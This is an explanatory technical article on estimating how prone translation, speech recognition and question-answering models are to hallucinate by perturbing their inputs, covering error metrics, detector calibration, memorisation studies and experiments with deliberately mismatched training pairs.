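# Estimating how prone a model is to hallucinate by altering its inputs, without its training data

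## What an input-altering test measures

A translation or speech recognition model hallucinates when it produces text, usually fluent, that is unrelated to its input. In question answering, a hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or unsupported. An input-altering test, or perturbation probe, checks for hallucination by deliberately changing a model's inputs, for instance by adding noise to a recording or misspelling a word, and comparing the outputs before and after. The tester must be able to use the model but does not need its training data. The idea comes from machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) described a way to provoke outputs "completely untethered from the source material". *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) turned the idea into a test of whole speech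 recognisers.

An input-altering test measures a model's susceptibility, which is how readily the model hallucinates across a stated range of inputs. Susceptibility is a property of the whole model, not of any single output. Any measurement of it must be reported with the range of inputs, because a speech recogniser can be reliable on audiobooks and unreliable on phone calls.

### Hallucination, ordinary error and oscillation

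*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) includes a German sentence whose correct English translation is "this can only be detected if controls undertaken are more rigorous". One of the paper's experimental models produced "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and more text like it, which is passable English but has nothing to do with controls.

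Frieske and Shi give a similar example from speech recognition. The recording contains "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now", but the transcript begins "will you let annabel ask her if she sees what it is". The same paper also gives an ordinary recognition error, "miller made her roughly" for "millimeter roughly", which is wrong but can be explained by the sounds. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction in *HALAS*, where they hired ten annotators to mark hallucinations in the output of seven recognisers. In their study, a hallucination has "no phonetic correspondence" with the audio.

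Often only part of an output is hallucinated. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", which contains ordinary errors. It then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", which is invented. The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 recordings (1.4%), and the surrounding text was often highly accurate.

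Question answering needs its own definition of hallucination, because a bare question contains little for an answer to be unfaithful to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which they treat as one kind of error; spelling mistakes are another. They asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The change of definition matters in practice because a tester can cut the speech out of a recording, but can't change a question in a way that deletes whatever the model has learned about a birthday, which is stored in its parameters.

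Oscillation is output that repeats a word or phrase many times, and it can occur with or without hallucination. Raunak and colleagues give an example of both, in which a sentence about pizza production came out as a looping passage about the United States. Koenecke and colleagues describe a loop about Cinderella's arrival at the ball that kept the speaker's meaning. Barański and colleagues had annotators tag loops separately from hallucinations. In recordings they had picked for their difficulty, they found loops in 1.1% of outputs on average, compared with 30.9% for hallucination.

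### Why an average error rate can hide hallucination

The usual score for a speech recogniser is the word error rate, or WER. A program aligns the output with a correct transcript using as few word edits as possible, counts the substituted, inserted and deleted words ($S$, $I$ and $D$), and divides by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = 100 \times \frac{S + I + D}{N}$$

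*Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a 13-word phone call transcribed with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a word error rate (WER) of 76.9%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. It treats all words equally, so omitting "of" raises it as much as omitting "Tuesday".

Translation has BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, modelled on WER. BLEU rewards overlap with human reference translations, so higher is better. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it takes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference ($p_1$ to $p_4$). It caps the credit for repetition: an output with ten copies of "the" against a reference with two gets credit for two. A brevity penalty then lowers the score of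 outputs that are too short, where $c$ is the total length of the output and $r$ that of the references:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Both scores pool their counts over the whole test set before dividing, which hides hallucination. Suppose two recognisers each transcribe 1,000 utterances of 20 words with a WER of 8%, or 1,600 word errors each. Model A scatters its errors singly. Model B replaces 40 whole utterances with unrelated text of the same length, which accounts for 800 errors, and scatters the other 800. Their WERs are equal, but their hallucination rates are 0% and 4%. The sentence error rate (the share of utterances with at least one wrong word) even makes Model B look better. If the scattered errors fall at random, it is about 81% for Model A and 59% for Model B.

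Pairs like this exist among released models. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) introduced the hallucination error rate (HER), which is the share of test items whose output a judge labels a hallucination. It reported HER alongside WER for many recognisers. The table shows some of its near-equal pairs and one from Barański and colleagues.

| Speech | Model | WER (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Source |
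|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home environments | SeamlessM4T-large | 58.9 | 34.6 | Atwany and colleagues |
| Home environments | HuBERT-large | 58.5 | 14.3 | Atwany and colleagues |
| Conversation | SeamlessM4T-large | 44.0 | 23.5 | Atwany and colleagues |
| Conversation | wav2vec2-large | 43.4 | 6.2 | Atwany and colleagues |
| Earnings calls | Parakeet | 42.9 | 33.7 | Barański and colleagues |
| Earnings calls | CrisperWhisper | 41.1 | 21.4 | Barański and colleagues |
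| Clean audiobooks | Whisper large-v3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | Atwany and colleagues |
| Clean audiobooks | HuBERT-large | 2.2 | 0.1 | Atwany and colleagues |

There is some reason to doubt the labels. Atwany and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge, and it agreed with a human annotator on 60% of items, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. People labelled the earnings calls, but to collect more hallucinations, Barański and colleagues chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed. Still, labelling noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 23.5% to 6.2%.

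Each percentage in the audiobook rows is based on 1,000 recordings, so the comparison is between three hallucinations and one. This is a different problem: on easy inputs, natural hallucinations (those on unaltered inputs) are too rare to compare models with. Altering the inputs can produce more failures from the same test set.

A high word error rate (WER) on a single utterance doesn't reliably identify a hallucination, so checking WER can't replace altering the input. Barański and colleagues plotted the WER of individual utterances and found a large overlap between clean and hallucinated outputs, with hallucinations at a WER as low as 6.25%. A short invented phrase barely raises the WER of a long, accurate transcript, while a two-word utterance with both words transcribed wrongly has a WER of 100%.

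### Two opposite logics of alteration

When altering an input changes the model's output, the change may be a good or bad sign, depending on how the alteration affected the correct answer.

A meaning-preserving perturbation should leave the correct output unchanged, so a changed output counts against the model. Raunak and colleagues added one common word to the start of a German sentence. The translation may gain a stray word, but it should not become a different sentence. If an acceptable translation becomes a hallucination, this is called hallucination under perturbation. The tester also has to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Koenecke and colleagues sent the same audio to Whisper in April and May 2023 and often got different invented text each time. They found the inventions through these differences.

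An evidence-removing perturbation deletes or hides what the answer depends on, so an unchanged output counts against the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, asked yes/no questions about medical images, then repeated them without the image. Averaged over seven models and three question sets, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, but 60.4% of answers stayed the same and average confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.79. The agreement figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated series of yes/no answers with these proportions would match about half the time. The high confidence is harder to justify when the image is missing.

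Evidence removal is unusually easy to score in speech recognition, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings.

Confusing tests that preserve meaning with tests that remove it reverses the interpretation of a result. Suppose a speech recogniser outputs "thank you" for every recording. Its output stays the same when faint noise is added, which looks like perfect stability under a meaning-preserving test. It also stays the same when the speech is deleted, which is the worst possible result on a test that removes meaning. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image classifiers are too sensitive to changes that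 should not matter and too insensitive to many that should. Reducing one fault can worsen the other. For example, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that defences against small distortions of handwritten digits made classifiers give the same label even after the digit itself had changed. Both results concern images, so they only suggest that speech and translation models may have similar problems.

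Whether an alteration preserves the right answer can depend on its strength. A light hiss over a recording leaves the words intelligible, but a loud enough burst drowns them out, and the original transcript is then no longer the obvious right answer. A tester who turns up the noise has to check at each level that a person can still make out the speech.

An answer that stays the same after its evidence is removed may still be true. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a US travel guide that says which side of the road cars drive on. If that sentence is deleted, a model may well still answer "the right" from general knowledge. On one question set built with deliberately unanswerable versions of each text, between 18.3% and 22.4% of correct answers stayed the same when the model read the unanswerable version. An unchanged answer is therefore unsupported by the text, but not necessarily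 false. *SELD* also pairs every deletion of evidence with a deletion of the same length elsewhere in the text, because removing any text can disturb a model.

### Flagging an output, estimating a rate, ranking models

People use the outcome of such tests for three different jobs, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Input-altering tests are most often used to decide whether a given output is a hallucination. Their accuracy is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct output; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barański and colleagues got up to 0.81 with simple text measures that compare a transcript with the correct one. In their medical-image study, Wu and colleagues tried to detect any wrong answer, and got 0.736 with a score based on removing or degrading the image. Methods that ask the same question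 several times and treat agreement as a sign of correctness reached only 0.555 to 0.575, because the model repeated many of its wrong answers every time. Some of that gap may come from training, since the image-based score's weights are learned from answers already marked right or wrong.

Estimating one model's hallucination rate is harder, because AUROC measures only how well scores rank outputs. *HalluScan* (2026) compared detection methods and found that the one whose scores best matched actual hallucination rates came fourth of six by AUROC. Another method gave most outputs a score between 0.05 and 0.20, although the actual hallucination rates in that range were 39% to 69%.

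A detector that gives yes/no verdicts distorts the rate in a way one can write down. Let $s_e$ be the share of hallucinations it catches, $s_p$ the share of good outputs it passes, and $p$ the share of all outputs it flags. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true rate $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1}$$

For the two recognisers with equal WER, a good detector might have $s_e = 0.80$ and $s_p = 0.95$. It would flag 8% of Model B's outputs, twice the true rate of 4%, and 5% of Model A's, although Model A never hallucinates. The formula corrects both figures, but only if $s_e$ and $s_p$ are known. It also fails when the detector flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on language models as judges of customer-service agents, points out that a flagged rate near zero from an insensitive judge is almost no evidence about the true rate.

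Ranking several models also requires a detector that treats them alike. If the detector above passes only 90% of Model A's good outputs, perhaps because A's scattered errors look suspicious, it flags 10% of A's outputs and 8% of B's, which reverses their ranking. This danger matters most for a susceptibility test because the detector then mistakes ordinary inaccuracy for hallucination.

Comparing AUROC figures across models does not help either. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that a detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average over the types of hallucination a model produces. If a detector scores 0.9 on one type and 0.6 on another, it will score 0.84 on a model whose hallucinations are 80% the easier type, and 0.66 on a model where that share is 20%. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) found that even the order of the detectors changes between families of small language models, and recommends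 checking a detector again on each new model. Detectors seem to transfer better between speech recognisers. Those that Barański and colleagues trained on six recognisers did about as well on a seventh as detectors trained on the seventh itself (0.828 against 0.829). But this result concerns flagging utterances, and does not establish whether the detectors would correctly rank the seven recognisers by how prone they are to hallucinate.

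### What the tester needs access to

A tester who can see only a model's outputs can alter its inputs and compare the resulting texts. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, says the main advantage of such methods is that they work on any model one can query. It adds that consistency between outputs is only an indirect measure of factual support.

Many commercial services also return the probabilities of the words a model considered. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that these allow more accurate estimates, because the evaluator can read the distribution directly instead of approximating it with repeated samples. The probabilities can also reveal changes that don't appear in the text. Lei and Liu compare a model's scores for every possible next word before and after a deletion. Among cases where the answer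 stayed the same, their method identified the deletion that removed evidence 82.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it needs scores for the whole vocabulary, not just the few most likely words.

Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, can carry still more information. Barański and colleagues gave a classifier Whisper's activations, and it flagged hallucinations better than two language models that had the correct transcript for comparison. But *OpenHalDet* (2026) notes that such methods suit open models better than models available only through a company's interface, and according to *Mycelium*, their signals often depend on one architecture, layer or saved version. This dependence makes it harder to rank models of different designs.

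Usually only the model's owner can access its training data, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the owner as the typical investigator with that level of access. The colour terms in that title are common, but their meanings vary between papers. "Grey-box" means access to output probabilities in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), but access to a deployed system's logs and prompts in *AI Forensics*.

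A test that doesn't use training data may still need correct answers. Raunak and colleagues use a reference translation to check that the original output was acceptable before they alter the sentence, and Frieske and Shi need correct transcripts both before and after they add noise. Tests on recordings without speech don't need references, and neither do methods that only compare a model with itself. Other tests need accurate references, which can be hard to get. Barański and colleagues started from a published set of earnings calls that came with transcripts, but their annotators flagged so many mistakes that an arbitrator rechecked every one. In 14% of the examples, the arbitrator could not clearly make out the speech.

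## Translation models with known training data

Researchers who build their own translation models know every sentence pair the models learned from. They can check whether sentences whose translations fail after a small alteration have something in common in the training data. They can also deliberately add faults to the data and see how the trained model behaves.

### Inserting a single word

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues took German sentences that a model translated acceptably into English and inserted one extra token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). They then looked for cases where the new translation had almost no words in common with the old one. Later papers cite these experiments as Lee et al. because the workshop version lists Katherine Lee first.

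According to *Hallucination*, a page of online notes on the paper, the main model was a small version of GNMT, a Google translation system built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence token by token. The researchers tried inserting the 100 most common tokens in the vocabulary, the 100 rarest, 100 drawn at random from the rest, and punctuation marks. They placed each one at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, second to last, or at a random point in the middle. They could make the model hallucinate on 73% of the test sentences. With beam search, which keeps several partial translations instead of always choosing the most likely next token, the figure was 48%.

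These rates are high partly because the test makes so many attempts. Trying 300 tokens in four places gives 1,200 attempts per sentence, and a sentence counts as breakable if any one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $q$, the share of breakable sentences would be $1-(1-q)^{1200}$, so a $q$ of about 0.1% would give 73%. With 30 attempts per sentence, the same model's rate would be about 3%. Attempts on one sentence are not independent, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but two models' rates are comparable only if both were tested with the same number and kind of attempts.

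The team also tested a small Transformer, a newer type of network. Its BLEU score of 17.5 was slightly below those of the recurrent models, but it hallucinated only about 15% of the time. This is an early example of two models with similar average quality getting very different results on an input-altering test. One comparison between different architectures isn't enough to determine what caused the difference.

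Accounts conflict on where an inserted token does the most damage. According to one passage in the notes, tokens at the beginning caused the fewest hallucinations, but according to another, a common token at the beginning is the most reliable way to cause one. Raunak and colleagues also read the 2018 results as evidence that the beginning is the most damaging position. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) reports a test on 200 well-translated Romanian sentences, in which an inserted unknown token did less damage the later it came. A common token was less likely than an unknown one to cause a hallucination, but it makes the fairer test because nobody can say how an unknown token should be translated.

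The best remedy that Agarwal and colleagues tried was adding an altered copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. *Hallucination* reports that this protected the model most against the kinds of token and the positions used in training. This is a problem for a tester without the training data, because a model trained on sentences with an extra word at the front would pass a test that adds a word there but might still fail others.

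The team also suspected that the decoder, the part of the network that produces the translation, was unstable. They replaced its recurrent cells with a type that cannot behave chaotically, but hallucinations increased. Raunak and colleagues describe the attempts to develop a remedy from this idea as inconclusive.

### The two-threshold test

Raunak and colleagues cut the procedure down to a version that is easier to repeat:

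1. Translate the sentence and compare the result with the reference translation. Continue only if the adjusted BLEU score is above 0.09.
2. Put a common word at the front of the sentence and translate it again.
3. Compare the second translation with the first. If the adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, count a hallucination under perturbation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30 words, drawn at random from the 100 most common in the training data.

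Here, only the list of common words comes from the training data, and an outside tester could replace it with a frequency list for the language.

Adjusted BLEU ignores sequences of three and four words. As *Hallucination* describes it, single words have a weight of 1.0 and adjacent pairs a weight of 0.8. If the weights act as exponents, as they do in ordinary BLEU, the score is

$$\text{adjusted BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/c}\right) \times p_1 \times p_2^{0.8}$$

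where $p_1$ again refers to single words and $p_2$ to word pairs.

For two texts of 15 words, the first threshold is lenient. An output that shares half its words and two of its 14 pairs of adjacent words with the reference scores 0.105 and passes, so some of the "acceptable" translations may be quite poor. The second threshold is strict about what counts as a hallucination. A single shared pair, such as "in the", raises the score to at least 0.016, which is too high to count. The test therefore misses some hallucinations, but it will rarely count a translation that has only become slightly worse, and avoiding that second error matters more when separating hallucination from ordinary inaccuracy.

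Very short sentences are an exception, because two reasonable translations of a four-word sentence may have no words in common.

### Memorised sentences break more often

Raunak and colleagues wanted to know which sentences make a model hallucinate when they are altered, and based their hypothesis on a theory of memorisation. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman informally defines memorisation. A learning procedure memorises the answer to a training example if the trained model gives that answer but probably would not have done so without that example in its training data. Feldman argues that real data often has a long tail of rare and atypical cases. A model has too little data to infer the answers to these cases from other examples, so it has to memorise them, which helps when similar cases turn up later. On this view, some memorisation is necessary for near-optimal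 accuracy on new data.

The hypothesis was that memorised sentences are the most likely to produce hallucinations when altered. To estimate memorisation, Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers on random subsets of a German–English corpus, each with about 101,000 of its 160,000 sentence pairs. For pair $i$, with source $x_i$ and reference $y_i$, they compared the models $h_k$ whose subset $S_k$ contained the pair with those whose subset did not:

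$$\text{mem}(i) = \underset{k:\, i \in S_k}{\text{mean}}\, M(h_k(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \underset{k:\, i \notin S_k}{\text{mean}}\, M(h_k(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $M$ measures how closely a translation matches the reference. If models trained on a pair score 0.95 on it and the others score 0.25, its memorisation value is 0.70. On average, a pair was missing from between three and four of the ten subsets, and the researchers excluded any pair missing from fewer than two.

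They then ran the two-threshold test on the 100 most memorised sentences and on 100 random others from the training set. They used three choices of $M$: chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters; BLEU; and exact match, which requires the whole output to be identical to the reference.

| Measure used to estimate memorisation | Memorised sentences that hallucinated (of 100) | Random sentences that hallucinated (of 100) | Successful insertions, memorised | Successful insertions, random |
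|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

The difference between 51 and 1 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. On average, only about eight of the 30 words made the model hallucinate on each of the 51 fragile sentences, so a tester who tried one or two words per sentence would have missed many of them.

The gap almost disappears under exact match, and the difference between 8 and 4 could easily be luck. Raunak and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the coarseness of the measure. If the models without a given pair get one word of it wrong, the pair scores no better than one they get completely wrong, so the top 100 fills up with sentences that needed little memorising. Still, the main result depends on how one measures memorisation.

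Two further checks support the link. The number of hallucinations rose as the researchers raised the minimum memorisation score for the sentences they sampled. When they kept only pairs missing from at least four of the subsets, which makes the estimates more reliable, none of the random sentences produced hallucinations.

They also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each source word contributes to the next output word. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes how these weights tend to concentrate on one point in the source sentence when a translation model hallucinates. Attention was similarly less spread out for the memorised sentences than for the random ones (an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.70).

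Some of the most memorised sentences are strange, which complicates the comparison with random ones. One is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the reference "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". An extra word greatly changes a sentence like this, and the test might well count "yum", a fair translation, as a hallucination. Raunak and colleagues observe that the memorised sentences look different from the random ones but leave measuring the difference to later work. They also report the number of hallucinations per 100 sentences but not how many sentences passed the first threshold, so a few of the random sentences may never have been tested with an insertion.

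### From training sentences to unseen ones

All 200 sentences in each comparison came from the training corpus, so the result shows only which training sentences are fragile. An outside tester would normally use sentences the model has never seen, and the comparisons did not test whether a model that memorises more will hallucinate more on those.

The long-tail theory doesn't settle this either. Raunak and colleagues assume without testing that it holds for translation, as Zheng and Jiang point out in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

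Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) came closer to an answer with a larger experiment in *Memorisation Cartography*. For each of five language pairs, they trained 40 models, each on a random half of a set of one million sentence pairs, which took about 1,200 GPU hours in total. Memorisation values from 20 of the models had a correlation of 0.94 with values from the other 20, or 0.84 when they used BLEU as the measure. The 2021 study's estimates, which came from ten models, are probably noisier, but this kind of noise should make the gap between memorised and random sentences harder to see, not create it.

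They also ran the 2018 test on 1,000 sentences for English-to-Dutch translation, using more than 300 tokens in four positions. Hallucinations again came disproportionately from heavily memorised sentences, but only in models that had trained on those sentences. This suggests that the fragility comes from memorisation rather than from some quality of the sentence that would make any model hallucinate.

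But they also found that removing sentence pairs with high memorisation values from the training data tended to make models more prone to hallucinate. Models trained on pairs selected for high predicted memorisation hallucinated less than models trained on a random sample. Memorised sentences are fragile themselves, yet having them in the training data seems to make the model as a whole less prone to hallucinate. Ranking models by how much they had memorised could therefore give the wrong order of susceptibility.

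### Four kinds of mismatched training pairs

Natural hallucinations, on inputs nobody has altered, needed a different explanation. Raunak and colleagues suspected wrong translations in the training data, which are common when software collects sentence pairs from the web. They tested this by planting faults. To the same corpus of 160,000 pairs they added about 21,000 mismatched ones, or 12% of the combined total, mostly using sentences from a larger corpus called WMT 2014. There were four recipes:

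- **Unique-unique:** 21,000 different source sentences, each with a different unrelated translation.
- **Repeat-repeat:** 21 source sentences, each with one unrelated translation, and every pair repeated 1,000 times.
- **Repeat-unique:** the same 21 source sentences, each repeated 1,000 times with a different unrelated translation every time.
- **Unique-repeat:** 21 translations, each repeated 1,000 times with a different unrelated source sentence every time.

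They trained one model on each mixture and one on the clean corpus. They tested the models on the standard test set and on a probe set of only 21 sentences, the sources used in the "repeat" recipes, and identified hallucinations by hand. The table gives the German-to-English results, with percentages converted to counts.

| Planted pairs | BLEU on the standard test | BLEU on the 21 probe sentences | Hallucinations on the 21 probe sentences |
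|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 20.59 | 0 |
| Unique-unique | 33.75 | 12.90 | 7 |
| Unique-repeat | 33.26 | 12.82 | 9, of which 8 copy a training translation |
| Repeat-unique | 34.03 | 0.55 | 16 oscillations |
| Repeat-repeat | 33.89 | 0.39 | Not counted |

The five models have nearly the same BLEU scores on the standard test, and three of the faulty ones score slightly higher than the clean one, so these scores would not identify the faulty models. One German sentence in the probe set is about an unpleasant situation "that we want to avoid in future". The clean model translated it well, but the unique-repeat model produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced such a victory.

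The faulty and clean models' scores match on the standard test because its sentences come from the same source as the clean data, while the planted faults use WMT sentences. The average score is accurate for that kind of text. On the 21 probe sentences, BLEU separates the faulty models from the clean one without counting hallucinations. Models can therefore have equal error rates on one set of inputs and very different rates on another, so a claim that two models are matched has to specify the inputs.

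The recipes also differ in whether the model trained on the 21 probe sentences. In the repeat-unique and repeat-repeat recipes, it trained on each of them a thousand times, with wrong translations. The repeat-repeat model reproduced all 21 wrong translations word for word, which shows little more than memorisation. The unique-unique and unique-repeat results are more informative for a tester, because those models trained on wrong translations of other sentences from the same corpus, and the fault spread to probe sentences they had not trained on.

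Different faults in the training data left different traces in the output. Raunak and colleagues suggest that repeat-unique data, which pairs the same source sentence with a new translation each time, destabilises the decoder, and that unique-repeat data trains the encoder, the part that reads the source, to represent unrelated sentences alike. They did not test these mechanisms. Even so, a tester who sees the same fluent sentence come back for several unrelated inputs has reason to suspect repeated wrong translations in training data they can't inspect.

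Nine hallucinations against none in 21 sentences is a clear difference, but the sample is too small to show whether unique-repeat is worse than unique-unique, because the 95% confidence interval for nine out of 21 runs from about 22% to 66%. The clean model had no hallucinations, but its true rate could be as high as about 13%. The effects were smaller from English to German, with three hallucinations for unique-unique, two for unique-repeat and ten oscillations for repeat-unique. The difference between three hallucinations and none could be due to chance. Each recipe was also used to train only one model per direction, so random variation between training runs may account for part of any difference.

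The planted faults are also more concentrated than most real ones would be. Dankers and colleagues found that models barely learned pairs whose two sides were largely unrelated, even after 100 passes through the data. Raunak and colleagues expect their findings to apply to large systems because web-based corpora also contain mismatched pairs, but they ran most of their experiments on the small corpus to save computing time.

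### Faults that pass from one model to another

Developers often train translation models on the output of other models. In distillation, for example, a large "teacher" translates the training sentences and a smaller "student" learns from those translations. Raunak and colleagues had their models produce such data and automatically estimated how many hallucinations it contained. The estimator flagged a translation if it was among the 1% least similar to its source and either repeated a phrase in a loop (an oscillation) or also appeared as the translation of other sources. It flagged 41 pairs in the original corpus, 120 in the clean model's translations and 688 in those of the unique-repeat model. It flagged 119 to 136 for each of the other three faulty models, close to the clean model's count. But it detected almost no oscillations, so the low figure for the repeat-unique model is weak evidence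 that its translations contained few hallucinations.

Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, followed this up on corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs in five translation directions. They compared each student with a baseline model of the same size trained on the original data. The students translated better on average, but they produced about 14% more natural hallucinations, estimated by counting translations that recurred at least five times. They also produced 31% more oscillations on average, although the increase varied widely and there was no increase for Polish to English.

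In the same study, the researchers also tested the models by removing evidence from the input. They cut off at least the last quarter of a training sentence and checked whether the model still produced the full translation. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the name of a website from the missing part. Among training translations that the models reproduced exactly, students produced the full translation from the shortened input 57% more often than baselines did.

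Dankers and Raunak also briefly trained the teacher further on 500,000 pairs that it already translated confidently and nearly word for word. Students of the adjusted teacher produced 59% fewer oscillations, while their BLEU changed by only 0.2% on average. Further training on random pairs did not reduce oscillations. This is the strongest evidence from translation that the failure rate can change at a realistic scale while average quality stays almost the same, but it concerns oscillation on unaltered inputs, which is only part of what a susceptibility test is meant to measure.

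The work on planted faults has the same gap. Raunak and colleagues ran the two-threshold test on memorised sentences but not on the models trained on data with mismatched pairs, so nobody knows whether adding a word to the front of a sentence would have distinguished those models from the clean one. Frieske and Shi later reused the recipes on speech recognisers.

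## Speech recognisers trained with planted faults

Frieske and Shi trained one speech recogniser on clean data and four on data containing wrong transcripts, then added noise to test recordings to see which recognisers would start to hallucinate. The translation work did not run an input-altering test on models with planted faults. Because Frieske and Shi knew which models were faulty, they could check whether the test identified a faulty model whose ordinary error rate looked normal.

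### Five recognisers

The clean training data was 104,014 utterances (360 hours) from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Frieske and Shi chose it partly because the effect of added noise is easy to see in such quiet recordings. They added 10,000 mismatched utterances (about 34 hours), which they call 8% label noise, and in a second round 20,000 (about 68 hours), or 16%.

The researchers created the mismatches using the four recipes from the translation study. Here, the first half of each recipe's name describes the recordings and the second half describes the wrong transcripts. For repeat-repeat data, the researchers repeated ten wrong pairs until they had enough, which works out to about 1,000 copies of each in the first round.

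All five recognisers were small Transformers with the same design and training settings, so differences between them should come from the data or from chance variation in training. Training included SpecAugment, a common technique that blanks out random stretches of each recording, here up to 100 frames (about a second at the usual frame rate). This may have made all five less sensitive to a second of noise than recognisers trained without it.

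### One recording through the algorithm

The algorithm extends the translation test from two thresholds to three. Take the 12-word sentence "captain lake did not look at all like a london dandy now":

1. Transcribe the unaltered recording and compute the WER. If the recogniser gets one word wrong, the WER is 8.3%. This is below the threshold of 30%, so the recording stays in the test.
2. Add one second of random noise at the start, with an amplitude of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and transcribe the recording again.
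3. Compute the new WER. Suppose the output is now the 34-word passage about Annabel that Frieske and Shi give as an example of hallucination. It shares no words with the correct transcript, so it has 12 substitutions and 22 insertions, a WER of 283%. Continue only if the WER is above 30%.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the new output and the correct transcript, which measures how related they are. Continue only if it is below 0.2.
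5. Compute the output's perplexity, which measures how unlikely a language model finds the text. If it is below 200, count a hallucination under perturbation.

If the WER is already above 30% in step 1, the tester doesn't add noise and applies the last two checks to the original output. If the output meets both conditions, it counts as a natural hallucination.

To judge a whole model, Frieske and Shi subtract the number of hallucinations with added noise from the number of natural hallucinations and scale the result by the size of the test data. If the result is negative, the model hallucinated more with noise than without it, and they consider it susceptible. They don't say how far below zero the result has to be.

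The speech test alters each recording once, whereas the translation test tried 30 words on each sentence, so their rates are not comparable.

### Telling unrelated text from misheard text

To compute cosine similarity, a program turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measures the angle between the two vectors. For an output $\mathbf{o}$ and a reference transcript $\mathbf{r}$,

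$$\cos(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\sum_i o_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i o_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 that they have nothing in common. Frieske and Shi do not say how they made their vectors. Two simple ways are to count how often each word occurs and to record only whether it occurs. The table shows the results of both for the three example errors in their paper.

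| Correct transcript | Output | WER (%) | Similarity, word counts | Similarity, word presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "millimeter roughly one twenty fifth of an inch" | "miller made her roughly one twenty fifths of an inch" | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "captain lake did not look at all…" | the passage about Annabel | 283 | 0 | 0 |
| "indeed ah" | "a ay indeed" and nine more repetitions of "ay" | 550 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

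All three outputs have a WER above 30%, so WER can't be used to tell them apart. Cosine similarity separates the misheard sentence from the hallucination, with one score well above 0.2 and the other well below it.

The oscillation in the last row is less clear. Frieske and Shi expect oscillations to have a high similarity because they often contain much of the correct transcript. This is true of their example if the vector records only which words are present. If it counts words, the copies of "ay" far outnumber the one correct word and the similarity falls below 0.2, so only the perplexity check keeps the oscillation from counting as a hallucination. Anyone repeating the test would have to guess which vectors to use, and the guess could change the results.

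Perplexity is based on the probability $P(W)$ that a language model assigns to a text $W$ of $n$ words:

$$\text{PPL}(W) = \left(\frac{1}{P(W)}\right)^{1/n}$$

If each word has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Jumbled words have a much higher perplexity, so the limit of 200 is meant to exclude gibberish. Frieske and Shi used a language model called FLAN-T5 Small because GPT-2 gave more extreme values. They found fluency measures less useful than cosine similarity and kept perplexity only as a supplementary filter.

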